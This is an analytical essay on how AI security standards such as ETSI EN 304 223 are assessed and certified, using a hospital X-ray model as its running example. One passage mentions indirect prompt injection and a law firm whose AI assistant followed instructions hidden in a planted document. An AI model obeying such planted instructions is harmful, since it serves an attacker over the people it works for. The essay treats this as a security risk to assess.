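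The sensible reading of "withstand" is that a system must resist attacks well enough for its use. If the word meant that no attack ever succeeds, probably no system would conform. ETSI itself accepts, in a provision on monitoring, that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems despite controls. The assessor therefore still has to decide how much resistance is enough.

ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report, discusses how to reach a verdict on a test and how to decide when there has been enough testing. In security testing, a pass normally means that the test found no vulnerability. The assessor still has to decide from many such results whether the system meets the provision.

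### Corporate risk tolerance: provision 5.1.3-1.3

The third provision requires the hospital, as the System Operator, to apply controls to the risks it has identified, based on considerations that include the cost of implementation "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". An assessor would ask for the risk analysis, the hospital's statement of the risk it accepts, and the list of controls. The hospital clearly fails if it found risks and applied no controls. It should also fail if it did not treat a risk that is unacceptable under its own policy.

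Two hospitals with the same software can both conform to this provision while tolerating different levels of risk. Suppose the first accepts one extra missed fracture in 1,000 X-rays as a result of attacks and pays for a radiologist to review doubtful cases. The second accepts one in 100, decides that a radiologist's review costs too much, and only limits who can upload images. The assessor can check whether each hospital followed its own policy but can't use this provision to object to the policy itself. ETSI doesn't require hospitals to write the policy down, so a hospital could state its tolerance for the first time during the assessment.

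ETSI's guide advises organisations to score risks by impact and likelihood, but its example shows how much discretion this leaves them. It rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk for a recruitment chatbot and a low one for a chatbot that summarises internal documents. Yet the guide's next provision uses document summarising as its example of an application that may be vulnerable to the same attack. The law firm whose assistant followed instructions in a planted document could have rated the risk as low and cited the guide in support.

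### Can anyone fail these provisions?

An organisation that has done no analysis, testing or treatment of risks fails the second and third provisions. One that has done these things badly still passes, so conformity doesn't show that the work was done well. An assessor can show that a measure is missing much more easily than that it is too weak, but the hospital mostly wants to know whether measures are too weak.

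The usual defence of omitting fixed thresholds is that they would soon be out of date. Suppose ETSI had limited successful attacks to 3% in 2025. Researchers would since have found better attacks, and a system that met the limit against the old attacks might exceed it against the new ones. Developers would also have tuned their systems to the attacks in the official test. No single figure suits both a system that reads X-rays and one that sorts holiday photographs.

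China's standard for generative AI services requires at least 90% of sampled outputs to be free of the listed risks. This pass mark works reasonably well for checking a model's ordinary answers, but it would be less useful for security, because an attacker deliberately looks for the outputs that fail.

The defence is a good reason to keep figures out of EN 304 223, where changing them could require another national vote, but not to leave them out of every document. ETSI could put them in TS 104 216, which its committee can revise alone. ETSI could also require Developers to set a pass mark before testing, state their assumptions about the attacker, and give customers the result. A company could still choose an easy mark, but the hospital would see it and could compare it with a competitor's. A written policy on risk tolerance that senior managers approve before the assessment would have a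 similar effect.

### Who does the checking

In a **self-declaration**, a company assesses whether its own system conforms to a standard. This is cheap and quick, and the company knows the system best, but it also has an interest in finding that the system conforms. Any organisation can declare conformity with EN 304 223 today.

In a **second-party audit**, a customer or someone acting for it checks the supplier. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative that helps organisations use AI standards, presents EN 304 223 as a baseline for supplier requirements and procurement, and as a way to make audit evidence easier to produce. The hospital's contract could give it the right to see the company's threat model and test results. However, few hospitals have staff who can judge these, and a company with 200 customers can't host 200 audits.

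**Third-party certification** means that an independent body assesses a company or product and issues a certificate. The certificate applies only to what was assessed. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a CEN-CENELEC technical report on conformity assessment covers products, services, processes, management systems, organisations and persons.

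A national **accreditation** body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, checks whether a certifier is competent and impartial enough for a particular kind of work. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the rules for bodies that certify management systems, ISO/IEC 17065 for those that certify products, and ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories. Companies sometimes describe themselves as "accredited to ISO/IEC 27001" when they mean certified.

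| Kind of check | Availability for AI security in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Available for EN 304 223 |
| Second-party audit | Available wherever a contract allows it |
| Accredited certification of a management system | Available for ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Accredited certification of an AI system against EN 304 223 | No scheme appears to exist yet |
| Certification against prEN 18282 | Not yet possible, because the text is a draft |

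A consultancy can still sell the fracture company an assessment against EN 304 223. Without a common method, though, the hospital can't tell whether another consultancy would have reached the same result. The outside auditors under the White House accord have the same problem. A testing laboratory might be more useful for now, because it could report that a stated attack succeeded in 30 of 1,000 attempts and leave the hospital to decide whether that is acceptable.

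Certifiers are starting to assess AI products as well as management systems. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that Britain's BSI began offering schemes in October for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and the management of product risks. None of them focuses mainly on resistance to attack, although a biometric test may well include attempts to fool the system. The British government was still exploring ways to support a good market for such services, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

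Any certificate also becomes outdated when the model changes. ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for systems that companies keep updating and retraining. Its technical specification TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), covers automated and continuing assessment that includes security. A program can compare the hashes at every release, and could also repeat a fixed set of attacks after each retraining. Automation would be of little help in judging whether a hospital's risk tolerance is reasonable.

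### Price, revision and actual use

ETSI provides its standards for free. Estonia's standards body doesn't sell ETSI texts and sends readers to the free download, though a commercial reseller charges for the 16-page draft of ETSI's standard. ISO and CEN texts mostly cost money, including the CEN-CENELEC technical report *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024). The price of one document is small compared with the cost of an audit, but it matters more to people who want to check somebody else's claim, such as a journalist, a patient group or a small hospital. They can read every provision of EN 304 223 for free, but they would have to buy prEN 18282 to see what its acceptance criteria require.

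The formal standards all change more slowly than attacks do. ISO normally reviews its standards at least every five years, and ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years to write. ETSI can revise a technical specification or report faster than a European Standard, but its guide has not been updated since May 2025 and still cites the provisions by their old number, TS 104 223. Assessors have to look up this year's attacks in sources such as the OWASP AI Exchange and MITRE ATLAS.

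There is little public evidence of how many organisations use EN 304 223. National bodies have adopted it because ETSI's rules require them to, so its presence in their catalogues is not evidence of demand. ISO publishes yearly counts of ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, but nobody appears to keep a similar count for EN 304 223. A company can also follow the standard without announcing it, so actual use may be wider than the public evidence suggests. References to the standard in tenders, or suppliers' published results for each provision, would be better evidence of use than another national edition.
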